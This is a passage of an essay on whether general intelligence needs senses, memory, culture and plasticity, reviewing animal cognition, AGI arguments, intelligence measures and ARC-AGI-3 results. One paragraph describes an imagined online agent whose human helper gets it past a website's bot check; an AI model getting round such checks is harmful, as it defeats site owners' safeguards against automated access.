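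Flight is also a much narrower achievement than general intelligence. An airliner can cross an ocean, but it can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or heal a damaged wing. These limits don't matter to airlines, which only need transport, but general intelligence by definition requires a very wide range of skills. A machine could surpass every mathematician and still, like the airliner, excel at only one part of what its natural counterpart does.

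### Intelligence in differently built brains

Evolution has produced flexible problem-solving in very different brains, an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at a similar trait. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Mammals have since evolved a neocortex with six layers. Birds lack this structure, and clusters of cells do much of the corresponding work. Even so, Pothos and Widdows cite evidence that corvids, such as crows and ravens, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. Parrots also solve problems. A captive cockatoo named Figaro bit splinters from a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts he could not reach.

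Birds and mammals both have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. Biologists have long disagreed about whether its sensory circuits came from a shared ancestor or evolved separately. In Science in February 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos by tracking when and where nerve cells formed and which genes were active in them. Although the sensory circuits of birds and mammals do similar jobs, their cells formed at different times and in different regions, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. In the same issue, Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues reported that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory nerve cell, which damp down activity, while many types of excitatory cell have diverged. Birds and mammals therefore apparently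 evolved different circuits partly from inherited components.

Octopuses are a more distant case, since their ancestors separated from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms. In a 1992 experiment, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch another octopus that had learned to attack a ball of one colour and ignore a ball of another. The observers then tended to attack the same ball.

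Crows, parrots and octopuses evolved flexible intelligence independently of mammals and without a neocortex, so it probably doesn't depend on a neocortex or on any single arrangement of nerve cells. But they all have rich senses, good memories and brains that change with experience, so we can't tell from them whether intelligence could exist without these features.

A defender of the requirement view could even cite convergent evolution as support. Octopuses have a separate brain region for learning, the vertical lobe, where connections can strengthen with use much as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. If similar learning systems evolved more than once, they are probably a very good solution. But the similarity may only reflect the problems that all animals face in staying alive, which a machine need not face.

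Cultural transmission is the one feature that varies widely among these animals. Most octopuses are solitary and live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around when her eggs hatch, so the young can't learn from her. They still become flexible hunters, which is reasonable evidence that an animal can solve unfamiliar problems with very little culture. But no octopus comes close to the human range of skills, and humans depend on culture more than any other species.

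## The view that the functions are needed but not their biological form

The function view is that general intelligence needs what the four biological features do, but not their biological form. A young octopus has no parent to teach it to hunt, but it still has to acquire the skill. Likewise, someone who holds the function view would accept that a machine without eyes could be generally intelligent if it had another way to find out what is around it. They would not accept this of a machine that had no way to find out, though some people who hold the one-route view would.

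### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) apply this reasoning to the body. They take embodiment to require presence in physical space, and grounding to require only that symbols have consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols. They extract four properties from five established definitions of intelligence and argue that an agent with all four properties would satisfy all five definitions.

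- *Motivation.* To pursue a goal, an agent has to rank some states of its surroundings above others. A system that only predicts the next symbol has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside, for example from people's ratings of a language model's answers.
- *Prediction.* An agent has to anticipate what comes next. This needs no grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone.
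- *Understanding of causes.* An agent has to know what its actions change. It learns this by acting and observing the result, which takes an environment with consistent rules, though not necessarily a physical one.
- *Learning from experience.* An agent has to tell good outcomes from bad ones and get better at reaching the good ones. Programs without bodies have done this in chess and Go.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding, because three of the four require it, but not a body, because none of them requires one.

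The conclusion about the body is better supported than the one about grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and an agent without a body could have them all, then a body is unnecessary. But showing that the four properties are enough does not show that every intelligent agent needs them. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. This leaves open whether prediction combined with something not on their list would satisfy them without grounding.

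They illustrate their position with an imaginary agent, a language model that runs on a server and roams the internet. It keeps files as its memory and writes its own software tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and carries out its requests, such as getting past a website's bot check, but the agent has to supply every idea. If the human tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, it might sell code fixes and charge for small programs, then compare average returns and expand whatever pays best.

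Ma and Narayanan claim that such an agent, if implemented optimally, could do arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the human could. They assume that computing power and energy cost almost nothing. The example shows how much work a person can do without leaving a desk, but it assumes the agent's success, so it isn't evidence that anyone could build one. The agent also relies on a human to transfer money and verify its identity.

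They consider the objection that computers are physical objects, so every program already has a body. They reply that a program gives the same results on any suitable computer, so its physical form is not part of the computation.

Another objection is that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the real world. Ma and Narayanan call this a practical limit and cite the sampling theorem, by which a digital recording can capture a continuous signal without loss if it takes samples more than twice as often as the signal's highest frequency. People hear almost nothing above 20,000 cycles a second, so slightly more than 40,000 samples a second capture nearly everything they can hear. This answers the objection about detail, but an agent that needs to learn causes also needs an environment that responds to its actions, which a recording doesn't do.

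They have more trouble with the objection that only a body gives an agent physical intuition. They reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that lives online doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence as they define it, but general intelligence covers a very wide range of tasks, and someone might ask an online agent whether a shelf will hold a fish tank. They also point out that AI systems have learned about gravity from visual data alone, but they concede that this is extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. They expect artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. So they are closer to the requirement view on what engineers should build than their title suggests.

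### How much counts as grounding

On Ma and Narayanan's account, not every system that receives data is grounded. If every such system were, the claim that intelligence requires grounding would be empty. Their account excludes a model that predicts tomorrow's temperature from a century of records, for example, because the model has no basis for preferring one temperature to another and takes no actions whose effects it could observe.

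However, a Go program easily qualifies as grounded. The board is outside the program, the rules are consistent, and wins rank above losses, although the stones stand for nothing beyond the game. Ma and Narayanan also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, and say their argument holds either way. If it can, every language model is already grounded and the requirement excludes very little. Their notion of grounding therefore rules out some data, but it covers almost any environment that responds consistently and scores outcomes.

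For general intelligence, it matters where the response comes from. Suppose an agent manages deliveries and treats a parcel as delivered when the courier's database confirms it. If the courier scanned the parcel but left it at the wrong house, the agent will be wrong and won't find out until the customer complains. A neighbour could walk over and check, but a camera on the porch would work just as well. A more defensible claim is that a system needs feedback from the things its tasks concern, through any channel. This claim would exclude many systems that meet Ma and Narayanan's definition, and it is easier to test.

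### Human abilities and their machine equivalents

Other defenders of the function view start with a list of human abilities and look for a machine equivalent of each. Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, does this in *Real AGI* (2024). By "real AGI" he means a system that can reason, reflect on its own thinking, act without close direction and keep learning. He thinks developers can add each missing ability to a language model fairly easily, compared with the work of building the model. For learning, he pairs four human kinds with their equivalents:

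| Kind of learning in humans | Equivalent in a system built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now | The context window |
| Semantic memory and habits, which build up general knowledge and routines | Changes to the weights from experience |
| Episodic memory, which records particular moments | A store of text that the system searches for passages close in meaning to the present situation |
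| Reinforcement learning driven by dopamine, which strengthens whatever led to reward | Reinforcement learning that continues after release |

Herd credited the systems of 2024 with "one and a fraction" of the four, apparently meaning the context window and a poor version of episodic memory. The distinctions matter because one kind of learning can survive the loss of another. Herd notes that a person with severe amnesia who can't remember particular events can still learn a fact through repetition. Claude Code can save a correction to a file, which does part of the job of episodic memory but doesn't build habits.

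Herd expects the abilities to strengthen one another. For example, a system that reaches a conclusion by slow reasoning could store it and start from there next time. Several commenters objected that joining components is much harder than he implied, and one argued that the system would have to learn the connections because engineers could not design them. Herd acknowledged that two such projects he had worked on were "a nightmare", but he thought language models would make the task easier because they are general enough to direct other components and interpret their output.

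*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) makes a similar argument from test results. Adam Khoja helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Dan Hendrycks gave substantial input to the article. GPT-5 had scored 57% overall, and Khoja and Hiscott judged how big an advance was needed in each ability where it lost points. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except one.

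Much of Khoja and Hiscott's case concerns vision. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a description in words instead of the picture. Enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, also lowered models' scores a lot, although the logic stayed the same. These results suggest that the models could reason well enough but had trouble seeing. Scores have since risen, as Khoja and Hiscott expected, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

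Khoja and Hiscott had less evidence about intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They expected improvement mainly because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once.

The exception was long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero. A long context window can give the impression of lasting memory, but Khoja and Hiscott call this a "capability contortion" and say it isn't practical over weeks or months. They thought solving the problem would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, perhaps one that makes lasting changes to the weights. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to Transformer, Sholto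 Douglas of Anthropic was more optimistic and predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### The brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a machine can do without most of biology. But he thinks the brain's way of learning is the part that matters most, and that developers who add parts to language models are working around its absence.

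In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start with random connections and run more or less one learning algorithm. He argues that the design has to be fairly simple because it fits in a small genome and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found and that language models lack. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, and Byrnes expects a machine with the right algorithm to do the same.

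Such a machine would not need a body of its own. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an FAQ for a general audience, Byrnes imagines an AI that founds companies as skilfully as the best fully remote human chief executive. The machine would not need realistic nerve cells either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a maggot nerve cell with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals how far the body has stretched. An engineer who only needed to measure the stretch could use a sensor that outputs one number. Byrnes is betting that learning can be simplified in a similar way.

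The cortex shows that a learning algorithm of this kind is possible, but the people who invented rockets had grown up learning from others. The existence of the cortex also doesn't show that language models can't reach general intelligence by a different method. Byrnes says he believes they can't, but he doesn't argue for this in that essay.

Byrnes gives part of the argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a network is trained on the moves of a program that gets better at a video game over a million rounds of its own training, and developers then freeze the network's weights. The network may have learned to copy the program's moves, but to keep improving as the program would, it would have to do with fixed weights what the program did by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks language models can similarly imitate a person who has studied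 category theory for a month, but not the process by which that person learned it.

In a thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail because it produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. He thinks that is too few steps to work up from nothing to matrices, then to matrix multiplication, and then to the ideas built on them. A student would also find the textbook unintelligible at first, but her brain would change over weeks of study until the sentences made sense.

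A commenter replied that the fixed number of layers need not limit the model, because it could write explanations for itself. It could work out an idea in its later layers, put it into words and read them at the start of the next pass. Reinforcement learning might also teach it to write notes it could use quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes just add more text to the textbook. He acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. The Erdős result that OpenAI announced two months later doesn't settle the matter, because a model could disprove an old conjecture with concepts it already had from training.

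Byrnes therefore holds the function view about bodies and nerve cells, and would accept silicon in place of living tissue. But he is close to the requirement view about plasticity, because he would not accept a file of notes as a substitute for lasting changes to the weights.

### Brittle substitutes and human lists

Defenders of the requirement view can object that a substitute may work only in the conditions its builders had in mind. One saved correction about dates is easy to apply, but thousands might contradict one another, and the assistant would have to pick out the ones relevant to a memo unlike any it had written before. Defenders of the function view can answer that an assistant that failed at this never had the function. But if they say so after every failure, no result could count against their view. They need to specify the function, and how well a system must perform it, before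 the test.

The objection from the one-route view is that the list of functions may itself be specific to humans. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten components from a theory of human cognition, and Herd took his four kinds of learning from the brain. Ma and Narayanan warn against this bias and leave out emotion, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals, but some of their five definitions come from psychologists who were describing people. A list based on bats might include echolocation. Similarly, the division between working memory and long-term storage might be unnecessary for a machine that could keep years of work in a context window and use all of it well. To defend an item on the list, someone has to identify tasks that a system without it would fail.

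The three views lead to different expectations about each feature. Few people think all four features are necessary, so each entry in the requirement column gives the prediction of someone who thinks the feature in that row is necessary.

| Feature | Requirement view | One-route view | Function view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory breadth | Systems without rich senses keep failing at some kinds of unfamiliar task, however much text they train on. | Systems with very few input channels match people across unfamiliar tasks, and more senses mainly make learning quicker. | Failures shrink once a system gets feedback from the things its tasks concern, through any channel. |
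| Pattern memory | Systems that look up or calculate answers fall short of systems that recall a large store of experience by likeness. | Systems with little stored experience do as well by searching and reasoning. | Performance depends on whether the right pattern is available in time, wherever the system stores it. |
| Cultural transmission | Systems that don't learn by imitation, teaching, language or records stay well below the human range of skills. | Systems reach that range from their own experience, without human text or teachers. | Systems need accumulated knowledge, but copying weights or pooling experience works as well as teaching. |
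| Plasticity | Systems with frozen weights stop improving in a new field, however good their notes. | Systems with frozen weights handle new fields well without keeping any lasting record of what they learn. | Systems that keep no lessons stop improving, while those that keep them in any usable form continue to improve for months or years. |

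## How biological and artificial intelligence are compared

Testing those predictions requires putting people and machines on the same scale. Researchers have proposed several scales, which measure how much a system can do, how little experience it needed to learn it, or whether it has everything on a list of human abilities. The same machine can score well on one scale and badly on another, so the choice of scale settles part of the dispute over the four features before anyone runs a test.

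### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gave a mathematical form to their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score.
- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far.
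- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, the environment's weight is 1/1,024. For a 20-bit program the weight is about one in a million, so the same success adds about a thousand times as much to the score in the simpler environment. An agent does well on this scale if it tries simple explanations first and drops them when they fail.

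The formula doesn't refer to a body, senses or nerve cells. It doesn't penalize frozen weights either, because an agent can base each action on its whole history. But the agent has to use that history well, since it enters each environment without knowing which one it is in. The measure therefore requires some kind of learning but doesn't specify the mechanism.

Hutter also described an agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score. It would consider every program that could have produced its observations so far, give more weight to the shorter ones, and choose the action with the best expected result. AIXI has no body and no teacher, so if you accept this definition, it is a counterexample to the claim that every possible general mind needs them. But it would need infinite computing power, so it isn't useful evidence about machines that anyone could build. It also keeps a complete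 record of its experience, so it doesn't show that a mind can do without memory.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can put almost any computable agent near the top of the scale.

### How efficiently a system learns

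Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent as it is and ignores what it took to make it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measures of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Without some of its detail, his formula is:

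intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it goes through while learning. A system scores highly if it becomes good at a very unfamiliar task with little prior knowledge and little practice. Chollet also restricts the comparison to tasks that people can do, because he thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a specified range of tasks.

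If the learner driver with 50 hours of practice and the Waymo model with more than 200 million miles drive equally well, they score the same on a measure of skill, but the learner scores far higher on Chollet's measure. However, she also started with priors, including eyes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and a childhood spent watching traffic. Chollet defines priors and experience using information theory, but nobody can calculate them for a real person. Researchers also disagree about whether a model's pretraining corresponds to a person's childhood or to evolution, and the answer can change the ranking.

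The two measures treat the four features differently. Suppose that rich senses only make learning quicker, so that a system trained on text alone would eventually reach the same skill. Someone using Legg and Hutter's measure could conclude that rich senses are unnecessary. Someone using Chollet's, which measures learning efficiency, would judge the text-only system less intelligent, even if the two people agreed on every fact about how it learned.

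### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, take a more practical approach. They wrote this framework at Google DeepMind, where Legg was among those who worked on it. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties:

- *Perception* is taking in and processing information from the surroundings.
- *Generation* is producing outputs such as speech, text and movements.
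- *Attention* is focusing on what matters.
- *Learning* is acquiring knowledge and skills.
- *Memory* is keeping information over time.
- *Reasoning* is drawing valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition* is knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking.
- *Executive functions* include planning, holding back a response and switching between ways of thinking.
- *Problem solving* combines the faculties above to solve problems in particular fields.
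- *Social cognition* combines them to interpret social situations and respond appropriately.

Evaluators would compare an AI system with people on these faculties in three stages. They would give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so the system couldn't have trained on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Finally, they would work out what percentage of those adults the system beat on each faculty. The resulting profile might place a system above 95% of the adults in reasoning and below most of them in social cognition.

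Burnell and colleagues cite Marr's distinction and measure what a system does, not how it does it. For example, they avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because that division may be specific to the human brain. They write that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra one will probably help. But they expect an AGI to learn in several ways, including by watching others, and they think it must retain what it learns to behave robustly. The framework therefore comes close to assuming the function view.

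It also affects how the assistant that saves Monday's correction in a file is scored. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the file would count as part of the assistant's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval from stored documents as a workaround that hides the absence of a real memory for experience. The assistant could get credit for remembering under one framework but not the other, even though both groups would agree on what it did.

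The faculties come from research on people, and Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. A machine that is weak in one faculty fails to match human generality, but they say researchers still need evidence on whether the weakness would also stop it from acquiring other skills. Their paper includes only hypothetical profiles, with no scores for real systems, and many of the tests do not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five least covered faculties, including learning.

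### Averages and missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues do give scores. They count each of their ten components as 10% of the total, and they scored GPT-5 in October 2025 as follows:

| Component | GPT-5's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
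| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |

GPT-5's scores add up to 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The tasks that test long-term memory storage are ones an office worker does without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone she met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

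Adding up the scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. An alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its score for memory storage is zero. If that score had been 1, its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 49%.

When ability scores are combined with an arithmetic mean, a high score in mathematics can make up for having no memory. A geometric mean makes every ability on the list required, because a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. Neither calculation can show whether general intelligence needs long-term memory, because choosing the formula already assumes an answer.

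Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one formula. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

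Fourati argues that averaging scores across abilities overstates progress because abilities depend on one another. In people, weak working memory can limit reasoning, and those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Under Fourati's measure, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would score less than 40%.

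That may be a better description of an amnesiac machine, but the exact number depends on choices unrelated to the machine. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to avoid multiplying by zero, so his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the strict value is zero. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4%. He also points out that GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, is closer to 24% than to 58%, the total he started from. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales.

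The strict measures also depend on which abilities are listed and how finely they are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the theory of human cognition that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Hendrycks and colleagues' own list leaves out several of these, including smell, touch and the control of movement. If it included smell, a geometric mean would give zero to any machine without a sense of smell and to any person born without one. Dividing the abilities more finely can also lower a score. GPT-5's 7 for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback). Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the parts would reduce the 7 to about 2.

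These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their 57% does not apply to later models.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet helped found the ARC Prize Foundation, which has built the best-known tests of how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

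The designers tried to give people and machines the same priors. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on basic knowledge about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to check that luck would not get anyone past the opening level.

For the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished that level. It is somewhat demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for using more actions than the baseline is quadratic. A player who needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%.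 A system can therefore score low because it was very inefficient as well as because it failed.

In March 2026 the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, which were both released soon afterwards. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

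Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that passes each new screen to the model and sends back its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over from one request to the next. One of Astra's notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the record when it gets too long. Keeping this record made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

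The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because it tests them all the same way. TNW criticises the many news reports, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people playing a game remember more between moves than what they wrote down. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

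In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. But the score counts only actions. It leaves out the reasoning a model does between actions, however long, and everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count as priors or experience. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted.

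These results do bear on plasticity because, as ARC Prize describes them, neither harness changes the model's weights. A system that only keeps records can therefore learn unfamiliar games with less practice than people need. That counts against the view that frozen weights prevent a system from learning anything really new. It doesn't settle what happens over months, because the designers intended people to finish each game in about 20 minutes. The large gap between the harnesses also suggests that how a system keeps its records matters a great deal, as the function view would predict.

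Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people deal with. The foundation also aims each new version of its tests at whatever people can still do and machines can't, so a very low score when a version launches is partly a result of that selection. The low score shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is across everything that general intelligence covers.

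### Unfair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines often neglect the difference between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows on a particular test. A crow that fails a written exam, for example, may still be able to solve the problem. Firestone argued that a fair comparison should place similar constraints on people and machines.

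One experiment he discusses put people under a constraint that machines normally face. Image-recognition programs sometimes label what looks like television static as an animal. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture is just static. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. Their guesses were much better than chance, so the programs' mistakes were less alien than they had seemed, although this doesn't show that the programs see as people do.

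Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the tendency to judge language models by human standards "anthropocentric bias". In one of the two forms they describe, researchers take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something about the test prevented the model from showing it. Andrew Lampinen found an example in research on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Earlier studies had concluded that models handled these sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people.

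The other form of the bias is to dismiss a model's success because its method differs from the one people use. If someone refuses to call anything memory unless it changes connections, as a brain does, then plasticity, one of the four features, is required by definition, and no test result could show otherwise. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to find out how the model's method works and how widely it applies before deciding whether it amounts to competence.

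Comparisons can also favour machines. Many human tests are informative only because of how people are built. Repeating a long list of digits tests a person's memory, but a model that still has the digits in its context window is doing something closer to copying. Tests validated on people may not measure the same property in a machine, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists among the open problems with the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

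Models may also have seen a test, or something very like it, in training. The foundation found signs of this in its two earlier benchmarks, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. While working on one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. The puzzles use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of learning something new, although Gemini may still have been able to solve other kinds of puzzles.

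### Estimates of the brain's computation

Some researchers compare brains and machines by how much computation they perform. Joe Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

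One of his methods starts with synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching them all takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a 10,000-fold range. The true figure could be even higher if processes inside the cells do more computation than the calculation assumes.

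Carlsmith compared this with other methods, such as scaling up from the computation needed to imitate the retina, and with physical limits on what the brain could do with its energy supply. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. One such chip could therefore run a system as capable as a brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, but a million would be needed on his high estimate.

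Both figures apply only if somebody has written the right software, which Carlsmith said might be very hard to create. They cover the computation needed to run such a system, and training it could take far more. An AI system can match the brain's raw computation and still lack memory or senses, so even a precise estimate would not show which of the four features general intelligence requires.

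## Senses and a body

One of the best-known arguments that general intelligence needs rich senses comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found AMI Labs. He argues that a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text, and that language models don't understand the physical world because text leaves most of it out.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

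LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, makes the estimate as follows:

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second.
3. The child has therefore received 57.6 million × 2 million bytes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes.
4. A language model typically trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

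A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish the text, but the child has still received slightly more data.

LeCun (2024) had claimed a far larger gap in *Objective-Driven AI*, putting the child 50 times ahead by assuming that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a model trains on 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The slides of LeCun (2025) already used the newer figures, with a tenth of the data per fibre and more than four times as much text. These changes cut the ratio from about 50 to about 1.2 in eighteen months, so it can't be treated as a measurement. Stopping at age four is also arbitrary, since an eight-year-old would have received about twice as much data.

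LeCun's conclusion depends more on what the data contain than on the ratio. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that language probably carries too little information for a system to build a good world model by predicting words. He also said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. So he doesn't think a machine must have a physical body, but he thinks it needs something much richer than text.

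### Bytes and learning

On the podcast, Fridman objected that language is already compressed. At LeCun's rate, a child who watches a cup on a table for one minute receives 120 million bytes, almost all of which repeat what the eyes sent a second earlier. The sentence "The cat pushed the cup off the table" takes 36 bytes and conveys an event and its cause. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's view that the child's data are redundant but full of information about how the world works. Redundancy can help, because a learner can predict the next moment only if it has something in common with the last.

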